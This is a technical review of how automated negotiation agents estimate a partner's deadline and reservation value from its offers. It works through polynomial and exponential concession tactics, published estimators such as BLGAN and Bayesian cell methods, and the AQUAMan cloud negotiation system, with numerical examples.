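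Bargaining over more issues doesn't help either. If the provider moves each issue along its own curve, as Faratin and colleagues proposed, every issue adds one coefficient that the customer can measure and one limit that it doesn't know. Since the deadline is also unknown, the customer always has one more unknown than it has measurements. In 2015, Baarslag and colleagues described estimating deadlines in multi-issue negotiations as an open research topic.

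### What published methods assume

The exponent can be found without knowing the limit or the deadline. In *An Efficient Technique for Detecting Time-dependent Tactics in Agent Negotiations*, Brzostowski and Kowalczyk calculate it repeatedly along the curve and average the results. In 25 simulated price negotiations, their better method came within about 1.5% of the true exponent every time. Ordinary regression did badly when the true exponent was 0.1. It gave values from 0.03 to 0.39 with almost no reported variance, so a close fit does not guarantee that even the exponent is right.

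A method needs more information to estimate the deadline as well. *BLGAN* (Sim, Guo and Shi, 2009) first estimates the partner's reserve price, then uses that estimate in a formula for the deadline. Baarslag and colleagues note that in such models either quantity can be derived from the other.

Yu, Ren and Zhang (2013) give the closest published statement of the ambiguity in *An adaptive bilateral negotiation model based on Bayesian learning*. They divide the possible deadlines and reserve prices into cells, pick a point in each cell, and fit a curve that ends at that point. They acknowledge that a point in the wrong cell can fit the offers better than one in the right cell, but expect repeated Bayesian updating to reduce the error. Updating can't reduce it for the three providers above, because all three curves fit every offer perfectly.

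Hou (2004), in *Modelling Agents Behaviour in Automated Negotiation*, reports that regression on past offers, together with heuristics drawn from experiments, can predict both the deadline and the reservation value without prior knowledge of the partner. But if the partner uses the polynomial tactic, the offers alone aren't enough for this prediction, because a line of different values for e, r and T fits them equally well. The regression's starting values or search limits determine which of these it returns.

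### How far a wrong limit shifts the deadline

Rearranging the formula for A gives

T = ((1 − r)/A)^e

If the customer's guess at 1 − r is wrong by a factor of k, its estimate of T is wrong by a factor of kᵉ. For small errors, the percentage error in T is about e times the percentage error in 1 − r. The formula used by Sim and colleagues has the same property, with 1/λ in place of e. Their estimate of λ also depends on the estimated reserve price, so an error in that price affects the estimated deadline twice.

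The next table shows how much depends on the exponent. The last column assumes a true deadline of 100 and a true reservation value of 0.4.

| e | Share of total concession made by half-time | Error in T if 1 − r is 10% too high | Latest deadline the offers allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 2% | 111 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5% | 129 |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 167 |
| 2 | 71% | 21% | 278 |
| 5 | 87% | 61% | 1,286 |

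A partner that concedes early gives the customer plenty of data, but the data are of little use for estimating the deadline. If the partner concedes late, the customer can estimate the deadline well from even a rough guess at the limit, provided that the customer knows e and A accurately.

If the customer instead uses the deadline to infer the reservation value, a relative error in T becomes a relative error about 1/e times as large in 1 − r. With e = 0.2, overestimating the deadline by 10% makes the estimate of 1 − r 61% too high.

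### Why late conceders reveal little early on

With e = 0.2, the share conceded by half-time is only (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, and small errors can easily hide so little movement.

Suppose the provider with e = 0.2, a reservation value of 0.4 and a deadline of 20 rounds again gives price a weight of 0.8. It always asks for delivery in ten days, lowers only the price, and rounds to the nearest dollar. Its limit is then 125 dollars, 75 dollars below its opening price.

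| Round | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in dollars | 200 | 199 | 199 | 198 | 194 | 182 |

Even if someone tells the customer the 125-dollar limit, it can't say much about the deadline by round 10. It can estimate e from two price cuts and then calculate

T = t·(total cut to the limit / cut so far)^e

Rounds 8 and 10 give e = 0.32 and a deadline of 32, while rounds 9 and 10 give e = 0.15 and a deadline of 17. These estimates differ only because of rounding. Comparing the prices in rounds 10 and 15 gives e = 0.18 and a deadline of 19.5, which is nearly right, but by then the customer has only five rounds left to use the estimate.

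The formula also shows why errors in e matter more early on. The customer extends the curve from the concession so far to the full concession, and the further it extends the curve, the more an error in its shape affects the estimate. In the earlier example with a deadline of 100, suppose the customer knows the limit but assumes e is 0.55 when it is actually 0.5. It then estimates a deadline of 113 from the concession in round 30 and 104 from the concession in round 70.

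### Measuring the curve in one's own utility

With the own-utility proxy, the customer sees only how much its own utility has risen since the opening offer.

In the simplest case, this gain is always the same multiple s of the provider's concession. The customer then sees the curve s·A·t^(1/e), which has the right exponent but an unknown scale. To calculate the deadline, the customer needs s·(1 − r), the total it would gain if the provider conceded all the way to its limit. It must therefore know the value of that limit in the customer's utility, which r alone does not give.

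Suppose the provider has a deadline of 100, a reservation value of 0.4 and an exponent of 0.5. The customer knows the reservation value and treats its own gains as the provider's concessions. With the first set of weights in the cloud example, a concession on price looks 0.375 times its true size and one on delivery looks 3.5 times its true size. The customer therefore estimates a deadline of 163 if the provider's early concessions are all on price, and 53 if they are all on delivery.

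An entry in the Automated Negotiation League (2025) avoids this problem because the deadline T is known. The agent scores the partner's offers in its own estimated utility and fits a curve with two unknowns, the concession exponent and the most utility the partner will eventually give it. At the last step, it proposes an outcome worth that much to itself. With T known, the scale of the curve gives the partner's limit in the agent's own utility, so the agent doesn't need separate values for s and r.

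A curved utility function also distorts the estimate of the exponent e. When the provider with the logarithmic utility for price gives up utility at a constant rate, its price offers seem to slow down, so the customer's estimate of e is too high. Suppose the provider has a deadline of 100 and a reservation value of 0.4. Even if the customer knows the provider's final price, about 132 dollars, the customer estimates a deadline of 89 from rounds 10 and 20, and 93 from rounds 20 and 40.

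Partners that change the mix of issues they concede on cause much larger errors. Suppose the customer weights price at 0.8 and delivery at 0.2, and the provider does the reverse. The provider opens with 200 dollars and ten days, then picks at random among packages near its target. Since it can only move towards the customer from that opening, the customer's total gain is between 0.25 and 4 times the provider's total concession.

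With e = 0.5 and A = 0.00006, the provider has conceded 0.024 by round 20 and 0.096 by round 40, four times as much. The customer's gain could be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.096 in round 20 and from 0.024 to 0.384 in round 40. Between those rounds, the gain could therefore grow 64-fold, which would imply e = 0.17, or fall to a quarter of its earlier value, which no positive e can produce.

Keeping only the best offer from each of many short windows, as IAMhaggler2011 does, removes most of this noise, but it also makes the curve bend in the wrong place. At first, the best package for the customer is one in which the provider has conceded only on price, and the customer gains four times what the provider gives up. Around round 58, the price reaches its minimum of $100. After that, the provider can concede only on delivery, and the customer gains just a quarter of what the provider gives up. The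 customer's curve therefore almost flattens, even though the provider is conceding faster than at any earlier point.

### What extra information would settle it

The most direct remedy is to learn the provider's limit from outside the negotiation, perhaps from a published minimum price. The customer can also infer the limit if it knows how the provider chooses its opening offer. In the model of Faratin and colleagues, an agent may open by conceding a fixed share κ of the distance from its best outcome to its limit. If the customer knows that κ = 0.1 and that the opening offer gave up 0.06 of the provider's utility, then 1 − r = 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6.

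Without such knowledge, the customer can assign probabilities to different limits. If it considers the three providers in the first table equally likely, its average estimate of the deadline is 98. The offers up to round 70 don't change these probabilities, because all three providers would have made the same ones. If the provider is still negotiating after the earliest of the three deadlines, the customer rules that deadline out and raises its average estimate to 111. The customer's conclusions about the deadline therefore depend on its initial probabilities, however many offers it has seen.

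Past negotiations can provide better evidence. If the same provider once conceded along the curve with A = 0.00006 and e = 0.5 and left at its deadline in round 100, the customer can calculate that its reservation value was 0.4. If that value hasn't changed, a new curve reveals the new deadline. Even if the customer never saw the provider leave, it can compare deadlines between sessions. With the same limit and exponent,

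T₂/T₁ = (A₁/A₂)^e

So if A is four times as large this time and e is still 0.5, the provider has half as long as before.

### When the curve itself depends on the deadline

The ambiguity exists because stretching a power curve in time has the same effect as shrinking it in height. Other curves may not have this property. Faratin and colleagues require only that the curve start at κ, stay between 0 and 1, and reach 1 at the deadline, conditions that TU Delft repeats in a comment in its example agent's code. Their exponential tactic is one alternative. Applied to utility, it sets the demand at

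u(t) = 1 − (1 − r)·κ^((1 − t/T)^β)

where β controls the shape. With β = 1, the utility given up, 1 − u(t), grows by the same percentage each round. The customer can measure its starting value, (1 − r)·κ, and its growth rate, −ln κ/T. That gives two measurements for three unknowns, so the ambiguity remains:

| Reservation value | κ | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.200 | 69.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 100 |
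| 0.1 | 0.067 | 117.6 |

All three providers open with a demand of 0.94, reach 0.81 by round 50, and make identical offers through round 69. The customer can tell the providers apart if it knows κ.

With any other β, the growth rate itself changes as the deadline approaches, and exact offers do determine T. But the differences can be too small to use. These two providers have very different deadlines:

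| Provider | Round 0 | Round 15 | Round 30 | Round 50 | Round 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4, κ = 0.1, β = 2, T = 100 | 0.940 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.453 |
| r = 0.12, κ = 0.068, β = 2.59, T = 150 | 0.940 | 0.886 | 0.805 | 0.656 | 0.394 |

For the first 30 rounds, their demands differ by less than 0.001. If price has a weight of 0.8, one dollar is worth 0.008 to the provider, so rounding prices to whole dollars would hide the difference.

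Mok (2002), in *Integration of Learning, Situational Power and Goal Constraints Into Time-Dependent Electronic Negotiation*, tried to recover this tactic from the first five price offers. It has five unknowns when applied to price: the two ends of the price range, the deadline, κ and β. Mok found no algebraic solution, even with mathematical software, and regression didn't always converge. One of Mok's formulas calculates the deadline from the slope and curvature of the price curve at the first offer:

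T = −(slope/curvature)·(β·ln κ + β − 1)

When β = 1, the formula still contains the unknown κ, as the ambiguity implies. Mok estimates the slope and curvature by fitting a cubic curve to the offers, then searches for the values of the remaining unknowns that fit best. The formula uses the slope and curvature at the first offer, where Mok's simulations estimated them less accurately than at later offers.

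With the rule that Sim and colleagues use to generate offers, different deadlines can be told apart much sooner than with the ordinary polynomial tactic. In each round t, an agent with deadline T gives up the fraction (t/T)^(1/e) of the distance remaining to its limit, whereas the polynomial tactic follows one curve from the opening offer. Suppose e = 1, and one provider starts 60 dollars above its limit with a deadline of 100, while another starts 30 dollars above its limit with a deadline of 50. Both cut the price by 60 cents in the first round. By round 10, the first has come down by 26 dollars and the second by 21. Under the polynomial tactic, both would have come down by exactly 6 dollars.

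If e is also unknown, three exact price cuts give the customer three equations for e, the limit and the deadline. Sim and colleagues' agent instead estimates the limit separately and calculates the deadline from that estimate.

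## A cloud system that guesses each user's deadline from the provider's own gains

*AQUAMan* (Najjar, Boissier and Picard, 2017) describes a negotiation system that combines the own-utility proxy with deadline estimation. A company sells software over the internet and rents the computing capacity to run it. Each user has an agent that bargains over the service with a delegate, an agent the company assigns to that user. A coordinator oversees the delegates, which may number in the thousands. The company wants a set share of users, say 95%, to accept the service while keeping its average spending per user within a set limit.

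The provider has to guess the user's deadline so that it can make a better offer before the user gives up and leaves. The customer in the cloud example instead wanted to outwait the other side.

### From an offer to a place in the queue

A delegate judges an offer by what the service would cost the company, so a cheaper request gives it a higher utility. Suppose it can spend at most $0.60 on a user and would ideally spend $0.10. If the user first asks for a service that costs $0.50 and then for one that costs $0.45, the delegate's utility rises by 0.05/0.50 = 0.10, and it records a concession of 0.10. Delegates keep this record all the time. When the share of finished negotiations that ended in acceptance falls below the target, the coordinator switches on the rest of the procedure:

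1. Each delegate watches its estimates until the user's concessions are clearly shrinking.
2. It then runs a non-linear regression, which searches for the deadline and the curve shape that best fit the recorded concessions. Subtracting the current cycle (the system's word for a round) gives the time the user has left.
3. The coordinator sorts these users by remaining time, shortest first, and works out how many more acceptances it needs to get back to the target.
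4. It picks that many users from the top of the list. Their delegates get a larger budget and raise their offers over the time they think the user has left.

The extra money comes from deals that close below a delegate's limit. If a delegate with a limit of $0.60 settles for $0.45, the remaining $0.15 goes into a pool, which the coordinator divides among the users it has picked.

Najjar, Picard and Boissier give more detail in a longer French account, *Négociation multi-agents résistante aux pics de charge pour améliorer l’acceptabilité des services* (2018). Other systems update their model of the partner after every offer, but each delegate runs its regression only once, because repeating it for thousands of users would itself use up rented capacity. If the delegate runs the regression early, it has few data points to work with, but if it waits, the user may leave first. The delegate's estimates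 are noisy, so it smooths them before checking whether they are falling.

Pittl and colleagues write in their survey that the 2017 paper did not focus on a concrete method for inferring the deadline. The paper does name a method, non-linear regression, and explains when to run it, but the curve that the delegate fits appears only in the later accounts. The survey also describes the estimates as a way to lower the acceptance threshold. In the French paper, however, delegates concede at a constant rate until their own deadline and use the estimates only to infer the user's deadline.

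### Meeting the acceptance targets

Najjar and colleagues tested the system on 10,000 simulated users with random preferences. The services that users would accept cost the company between $0.10 and $0.90. An ordinary delegate could spend up to $0.60, so about a quarter of the users wanted more than it could offer. For a user at the top of the list, the limit could rise by half, to $0.90.

| Acceptance target | Average cost per user |
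|---|---|
| 95% | $0.55 |
| 90% | $0.52 |
| 85% | $0.50 |
| No adaptation (77% accepted) | $0.44 |

The system reached all three targets and stayed below the average limit of $0.60. With a 95% target, acceptance stayed at 95% for arrival rates from 20 to 320 users a minute but fell to 93.3% at 2,500 a minute, when the whole population arrived in about four waves. The coordinator reacts only after negotiations have failed, and at that rate many fail at once.

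The costs suggest that some of the extra money improved offers to users who would have accepted anyway. The averages presumably cover only users who accepted, because the pool contains savings from completed deals only. If so, for every 100 users, the company spends 77 × $0.44 = $33.88 without adaptation and 95 × $0.55 = $52.25 with it. The extra $18.37 brings 18 more acceptances, or $1.02 each, although no user needs a service costing more than $0.90. Sorting the list by deadline alone would likely cause this, since a user who is about to leave may still be willing to take the ordinary offer.

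### How accurate were the deadline estimates?

The 2017 paper reports no error for the estimated deadlines, and its acceptance rates can't be used to measure that error. Suppose a user will reject anything that costs less than $0.88. Its delegate has offered $0.60 and can now go up to $0.90, in equal steps over the time it estimates is left.

| Cycles actually left | Delegate's estimate | Highest offer before the user leaves | Result |
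|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | $0.90 | Accepts |
| 10 | 10 | $0.90 | Accepts |
| 10 | 13 | $0.83 | Leaves |
| 60 | 63 | $0.89 | Accepts |

If the estimated deadline is too early, the delegate only raises its offer in bigger steps and may offer a few cents more than needed. The company can lose the user if the estimate is too late, but mainly when little time is left. A system that starts early enough could therefore meet its acceptance target even with poor estimates.

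Two other accounts of the same system do report an error. The conference slides *Négociation «one-to-many» adaptative pour améliorer l’acceptabilité des services d’un fournisseur SaaS* (Najjar, Boissier and Picard, 2017) give an average error of three cycles in either direction. The French paper gives an average of about six cycles and explains this as overestimating or underestimating by three. The two figures agree only if six is the full range, from three cycles before the true deadline to three after it.

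Even an error of six cycles would be a good result. The users' deadlines were drawn at random between 40 and 120 cycles. If they were spread evenly over that range, a delegate that ignored the offers and always guessed 80 would be wrong by 20 cycles on average. The delegates clearly learned something about the deadline from the offers, even though they measured concessions by their own costs.

The test was a favourable one, however. Every simulated user conceded by the same rule, and the regression assumed that rule:

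concession in cycle t = (utility still demanded)·(t/T)^λ

The user starts by demanding a utility of 1, and its reservation value is 0. A larger exponent λ, which was between 1 and 8 in the test, makes the user concede later. In each cycle the user gives up a fraction of what it still demands, as the agents of Sim and colleagues do. This fraction depends only on the time t, the deadline T and λ. Suppose a user gives up 0.01 in the first cycle and 0.0198 in the second. These are 1% and 2% of what it still demanded. The fraction doubled when the time doubled, so λ = 1, and 1/T = 0.01 gives a deadline of 100.

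The ambiguity between deadline and reservation value under the standard polynomial tactic therefore doesn't arise here. The reported error measures how accurate the regression is despite noise from the proxy when it fits the right curve. It doesn't measure accuracy for users who follow a different curve.

### What shrinking concessions reveal

The delegate starts its regression when the user's concessions shrink. Najjar and colleagues reason that the user has by then made most of its concessions, whatever its deadline. Their rule makes it possible to check this. A user's concessions first grow, because (t/T)^λ grows, and then shrink, because the user has less and less left to give up. With λ = 1, the concession in cycle t + 1 is

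(1 − t/T)·(t + 1)/t

times the one in cycle t. This factor falls below 1 as soon as t(t + 1) exceeds T. For a deadline of 100, that happens at t = 10, so the largest concession comes in cycle 10. The same calculation for other exponents gives the following results, all for a deadline of 100:

| λ | Cycle of the largest concession | Share of range conceded by then | Cycle by which 99% is conceded |
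|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 43% | 29 |
| 3 | 42 | 57% | 64 |
| 8 | 76 | 64% | 89 |

If the delegate acts as soon as the concessions start to shrink, a user with λ = 1 still has more than half of its range left to concede. Waiting for a clear decline helps, because that user's concessions shrink fastest around cycle 18, and by then it has conceded 84% of its range. So the reasoning is roughly right about how much the user has conceded.

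It does not show how soon the user will leave. In cycle 18, the user with λ = 1 still has 82 cycles left. Najjar and colleagues call such a user "linear", but it concedes 99% of its range in the first 29 cycles and then stays almost at its limit for the remaining 71. A user that conceded at a constant rate, the ordinary sense of "linear", would have conceded 29% by cycle 29.

The peak can also come at the same time for users with very different deadlines. A user with λ = 3 and a deadline of 100 makes its largest concession in cycle 42, with 58 cycles left. A user with λ = 8 and a deadline of 52 also makes its largest concession in cycle 42, but with only 10 cycles left. The peaks are 0.035 and 0.082 high in the users' own utility, but the delegate measures them on the scale of its own costs, which can stretch or shrink either one. To tell the two users apart, the regression has to rely on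 how steeply the concessions rise and fall around the peak.

### Partners that never set off the trigger

Under the standard polynomial tactic, the decline that the delegate waits for may never come. A Boulware user with e = 0.2 and a deadline of 100 concedes more in every cycle than in the one before, and its largest concession, 4.9% of its range, comes in the last cycle. Unless noise in the estimates looks like a decline, the delegate never runs its regression, and the user leaves without reaching the priority list.

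A user with e = 1 makes equal concessions throughout, so it doesn't set off the trigger either. A Conceder, with e above 1, makes its largest concession at the start and would set off the trigger almost immediately, no matter how late its deadline is.

The standard tactic raises t/T to the power 1/e, so exponents λ from 1 to 8 correspond to values of e from 1 down to 0.125. If the users in the test had used their exponents in the standard formula, none would have set off the trigger. Their delegates would have kept the ordinary limit of $0.60, and acceptance would probably have stayed near the company's 77% without adaptation. Both rules describe users that concede according to elapsed time, and their formulas look very similar.

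The proxy can also cause the opposite mistake. A partner might behave like the earlier cloud provider, which reached its limit on price and then conceded only on delivery. A delegate facing that partner would fit its curve to a decline that existed only in the delegate's own utility.

### Repeating the estimate

In *One-to-Many Negotiation QoE Management Mechanism for End-User Satisfaction*, Najjar, Mualla and colleagues (2021) replace the single regression with one that the delegate repeats in every cycle once the concessions start to shrink. An early mistake therefore no longer decides the outcome. But a standard Boulware user would still never trigger this process, because their concessions don't shrink.

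When the estimated time left falls to a set number of cycles, the delegate also treats the user's latest offer as the worst terms the user would accept, and the first offer as the terms the user would like best. It uses these two offers to calculate what it would cost to give that user an acceptable, good or excellent service.

The first of these shortcuts is safe for the simulated users, because the rule they follow brings them almost to their limit well before the deadline. A standard Boulware user with e = 0.2 and a deadline of 100, however, still has 14% of its range to concede three cycles before the end, so the delegate would get the user's limit wrong even with a perfect estimate of the deadline.

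The new system aims for at least 95% of users to get an acceptable service or better, 40% a good one or better, and 20% an excellent one. A good service gives the user a utility of at least 0.5 and an excellent one at least 0.75. The simulated users again had deadlines of 40 to 120 cycles. The paper compares the new system with AQUAMan:

| | 2021 system | AQUAMan |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or better | 95% | 95% |
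| Good or better | 40% | 0% |
| Excellent | 20% | 0% |
| Average utility to the user | 0.37 | 0.127 |

The better service cost considerably more. AQUAMan's low average fits its strategy of waiting until a user has given up most of its demands and then raising its offer only until the user accepts. The user therefore ends up with little more than its minimum.

Najjar and colleagues report acceptance, satisfaction and cost for the new system, but not the error in its deadline estimates. The coordinator can now sort its list of users by deadline, by the cost of satisfying each user, or by the difference in cost between a user's ideal service and its worst acceptable one. Sorting by this difference, and serving first whichever quality level was furthest from its target, came closest to the cheapest possible solution, costing 10.2% more. The later experiments used this method, so the estimated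 deadline decided when a user joined the list but not who came first. The reported results would therefore be even weaker evidence of the estimates' accuracy than those from 2017.

### Users that imitate the delegate

AQUAMan assumed that every user's concessions depended on time. The 2021 system also allows for users that play tit-for-tat. Fitting a deadline to their offers would make no sense. If a delegate concedes at a constant rate until its own deadline and then stops, a user that imitates it will do the same. The delegate would detect the sudden drop in the user's concessions, run its regression, and wrongly attribute its own deadline to the user.

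To prevent this, each delegate starts by treating its user as time-dependent but checks for imitation as offers come in. One sign of imitation is that the delegate concedes nothing in one cycle and the user concedes nothing in the next. The check has three settings: the cycle in which it starts, the number of past cycles over which it averages the user's concessions, and the smallest change in utility that counts as a concession. Najjar and colleagues set all three by trial and error because they found them too complex to define formally. Because the delegate again measures the user's concessions in its own utility, a user that gives up something the company doesn't value may seem to have conceded nothing.

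When the delegate decides that a user is an imitator, it stops trying to build a profile of that user. An imitator concedes only when the delegate does, so the delegate spreads its concessions over several offers and waits for the user to concede in return. It never offers more than the coordinator has allotted.

The experiments varied the share of imitators among the users:

| Share of imitators | With the detector | Without it |
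|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Satisfaction stays close to the targets, at no more than the cost without imitators | Close to the targets at first, then falling |
| Above 40% | Service costs more, and the company loses fine control over its quality | Satisfaction falls steeply at all three levels |

Without the detector, the cost per served user also fell, but only because fewer users got a good or excellent service. With the detector, the share of users who got a good service unexpectedly rose as imitators became more common, while the share who got an excellent one fell. The delegates had no profiles to help them tailor an excellent offer, so they gave many users something in between and paid more overall. Najjar and colleagues leave the modelling of imitators to future work.

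## Estimating the deadline and the reservation value together

AQUAMan's regression estimated each user's deadline but not its reservation value, because that value was 0 for every simulated user. Other designers have tried to estimate both from the same offers, most of them in bargaining over price alone. Many pairs of reservation value and deadline can produce identical offers, so each estimator needs a further assumption to choose between them.

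### A limit from an assumed mark-up

Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, estimate only the limit, but their use of Bayes' rule recurs in later estimators. In their worked example, a buyer thinks that a supplier's reservation price is either 100 dollars or 90, with a probability of 50% each. The buyer also believes that suppliers usually ask for 17% more than their limit. It therefore gives an offer of 117 dollars a probability of 0.30 if the limit is 100 and only 0.05 if the limit is 90. When the supplier asks for 117 dollars, the buyer calculates

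P(limit is 100, given the offer) = 0.5·0.30 / (0.5·0.30 + 0.5·0.05) = 0.857

Its average estimate of the limit rises from 95 dollars to 98.57.

This conclusion depends on the 17% mark-up. A price of 117 dollars is also 30% above 90, so a buyer that expected a 30% mark-up would draw the opposite conclusion from the same offer.

The mark-up also shrinks as the supplier concedes. Zeng and Sycara mention this but kept the mark-up fixed at 17% in their experiments. Suppose a supplier with a limit of 100 dollars comes down from 117 to 105.30, which is 17% above 90. If the two probabilities for this offer are the reverse of those for 117, the buyer is back at 50%. If the supplier repeats the offer, the buyer mistakes an ordinary concession for evidence of a lower limit and becomes 86% sure that the limit is 90.

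The experiments had no deadline. Prices ran from 0 to 100, and neither agent could propose the same price twice, so every negotiation had to end. Agents that did not learn changed their price by 1.5% a round. Joint utility is the product of the two sides' shares of the gap between their limits, so it peaks at 0.25 when they split the gap evenly.

| Who learns | Joint utility | Offers exchanged |
|---|---|---|
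| Both | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

The buyer did better when only it learned than when both sides learned, and the supplier did worse. Zeng and Sycara don't report how close the estimated limits came to the true ones. The suppliers that did not learn didn't follow the 17% rule, so one with a limit of 30 that opened at 100 would have looked like a supplier with a limit of about 85.

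The published bidding rule can't have produced these results. It has a supplier ask for 10% of the buyer's estimated limit plus 90% of its own limit. With a limit of 25 and an estimate of 100, the supplier would open at 32.5. Every buyer in the test could pay at least 50, so the buyer would accept at once, and the average could not have been 24 offers. The program probably swapped the two weights.

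Zeng and Sycara also prove that, in an endlessly repeated game, an agent that updates its beliefs does at least as well in the long run as one that doesn't. The proof requires that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out what its partner actually does. They acknowledge that real negotiations rarely meet such conditions and may end long before the beliefs become accurate.

### Fitting both numbers by regression

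*Predicting agents tactics in automated negotiation* (Hou, 2004) uses non-linear regression instead of Bayes' rule. The method assumes that the partner follows a single tactic from a known family throughout the negotiation. Hou found that agents using the method got better deals than agents using the existing tactics.

According to *Modelling Agents Behaviour in Automated Negotiation*, an agent can use its predictions to leave pointless negotiations early and to avoid breakdowns. Both decisions depend on the partner's actual limit and deadline, and a curve that fits the offers well may still give the wrong values. Suppose the provider opens at 200 dollars and takes off one dollar a round, and the customer can pay at most 140. A provider limit of 150 dollars with a deadline of round 50 and a limit of 130 with a deadline of round 70 both fit these offers perfectly. If the limit is 150, the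 customer should leave now because no deal is possible, but if it is 130, the customer can get a deal at 140 dollars by waiting until round 60.

Mok considered regression for the exponential tactic and found that it was more likely to converge when the starting values were close to the true ones. An agent that has never met its partner has no such values, so Mok's agent tries many combinations systematically. It first checks whether the partner's concessions are slowing down, which would rule out a Boulware partner. Then it tries values of κ, the share of its range that the partner gives up in its opening offer, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For each κ, it tries a series of curve shapes and calculates the deadline and price limits that go with them. It then searches more finely around the combination that fits the offers best.

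Mok found that learning improved both individual and joint results in 187,500 simulated negotiations, which also tested other features of the agents. But when β = 1, some of the combinations the agent compares fit equally well.

### A limit first, then a deadline

BLGAN, the agent that Sim and colleagues designed, estimates the two numbers in sequence. It needs both because of how it plans its own concessions. Suppose the customer opens at 120 dollars, can pay up to 180, and must leave after round 80. The provider's limit is 150 dollars and its deadline is round 50. The best the customer can do is to offer exactly 150 dollars in round 50, when the provider has no better choice. On the polynomial curve, where the price rises with elapsed time to the power λ, it must therefore choose

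λ = ln((150 − 120)/(180 − 120)) / ln(50/80) = 1.47

If the customer thinks the deadline is round 60, it will choose λ = 2.41 and offer only 139 dollars in round 50, and the provider will leave.

To estimate the deadline, the customer takes its current estimate R of the provider's limit and calculates what share of the remaining distance the provider gave up in each round. If Pₜ is the provider's price in round t, that share is

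fₜ = (Pₜ₋₁ − Pₜ)/(Pₜ₋₁ − R)

BLGAN assumes that this share follows the rule fₜ = (t/T)^λ, where λ is now the provider's exponent. The shares in two successive rounds then give

λ = ln(fₜ/fₜ₋₁)/ln(t/(t − 1))

T = t/fₜ^(1/λ)

Suppose the provider opens at 200 dollars and follows the rule with λ = 1. In rounds 3, 4 and 5 it asks for 194.22, 190.68 and 186.61 dollars. The estimated deadline depends on the limit that the customer puts into the formula:

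| Estimated limit | Estimated deadline |
|---|---|
| 120 dollars | 147 |
| 140 dollars | 76 |
| 150 dollars (correct) | 50 |
| 160 dollars | 31 |

An error of 10 dollars in the limit shifts the deadline by about 20 to 25 rounds.

The formula also fails for a provider that follows the ordinary polynomial tactic, even if the customer knows the limit exactly. If the provider lowers its price by one dollar a round from 200 to its limit of 150, again with a deadline of 50, the formula gives a deadline of roughly 10¹⁸ rounds in round 5 and still gives 848 in round 25. Equal price cuts are a slowly growing share of the remaining distance, and the formula gives a very distant deadline when that share grows slowly.

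### How BLGAN estimates the limit

BLGAN considers every whole-number price in the range as a possible limit, all equally likely at first. If the limit is R, it expects the provider's price in round t to be R·(1 + αₜ), give or take about one unit. The mark-up αₜ is not fixed, as it was for Zeng and Sycara, but changes with the offers:

α₀ = |1 − P₀/B₀|

αₜ = |1 − (1 + αₜ₋₁)·Pₜ/Pₜ₋₁|

B₀ is the customer's opening price. As long as the provider asks for more than B₀, these formulas simplify to 1 + αₜ = Pₜ/B₀. The expected price is then Pₜ·R/B₀, which equals the provider's actual price only if R = B₀. As published, the update therefore favours the customer's opening price as the provider's limit, whatever the provider offers.

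If a customer opens at 120 dollars and the provider opens at 200 and then asks for 190, the mark-up falls from 0.667 to 0.583. A limit of 120 dollars implies a price of exactly 190, while the true limit of 150 implies 237.50. After one update the customer is practically certain that the limit is close to 120, and the deadline formula then gives 147 for a true deadline of 50, as in the table above.

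A customer with this belief would stop conceding. BLGAN holds its price when its last offer reaches the partner's estimated limit, on the assumption that the partner will come down to it. The estimated deadline then does not affect its strategy. Yet Sim and colleagues report that their agent earned more when it learned the deadline as well as the limit, so their program may have used a different formula from the published one.

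Sim and colleagues tested a seller using BLGAN against a buyer whose concession exponent stayed fixed, with 50 random negotiations for each setting and deadlines between 9 and 100 rounds. The seller nearly always reached a deal, except when deadlines were below about 20 rounds, and its average utility was between 0.7 and 0.8. A seller using Zeng and Sycara's method got only 0.2 to 0.3. But they gave that seller the published weights of 10% and 90%, with which it asks for little more than its own limit, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method estimates limits better.

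The results also don't show how accurate BLGAN's own estimates were, because Sim and colleagues report no estimation error. They designed the agent to work even when its estimates are poor. After calculating an offer, it looks for a better price within 10 units of it, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly selects and recombines candidate prices. Early on, the algorithm mostly favours prices that are good for the agent, but by the agent's deadline it selects only for closeness to the partner's last offer. The agent can therefore concede late in the negotiation even if it has badly misjudged its partner.

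### Weighing pairs of limits and deadlines

Yu and colleagues estimate the limit and the deadline at the same time. Their agent works as follows:

1. It marks out a range of possible deadlines and a range of possible limits, divides the resulting rectangle into cells, and gives each cell the same probability.
2. In every round, it picks a random point in each cell, such as a deadline of 30 and a limit of 140 dollars.
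3. It draws a polynomial curve from the partner's opening price to that point and chooses the exponent that best fits the offers so far.
4. It calculates the correlation γ between the prices on the curve and the partner's actual prices.
5. It multiplies the probability of each cell by its γ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The agent drops cells whose deadline has already passed. The rectangle and the equal probabilities are a prior, although Yu and colleagues present the method as needing no prior knowledge of the partner.

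Suppose the provider opens at 200 dollars and lowers its price by two dollars each round. Its true limit is 140 dollars and its deadline is round 30. After round 10, five of the customer's candidates score as follows. The exponent is the power to which elapsed time is raised, so a value above 1 means the provider concedes late.

| Candidate deadline | Candidate limit | Fitted exponent | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
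| 30 (correct) | 140 dollars (correct) | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 160 dollars | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 120 dollars | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 40 | 140 dollars | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 120 dollars | 1.38 | 0.995 |

The first three candidates lie on the provider's actual line, so the customer can't tell them apart from the offers. The method also hardly penalises candidates that fit badly. The last candidate's curve gives a price of 169 dollars in round 10, when the provider asked for 180. It still scores 0.995, because correlation measures only how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship, not whether their values agree. If γ stayed at 0.995 for ten updates, a customer that began with even odds between this candidate and the correct one would still give this one a probability of 49% and the correct one 51%.

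Until deadlines start to pass and the agent can drop cells, the probabilities stay close to where they started.

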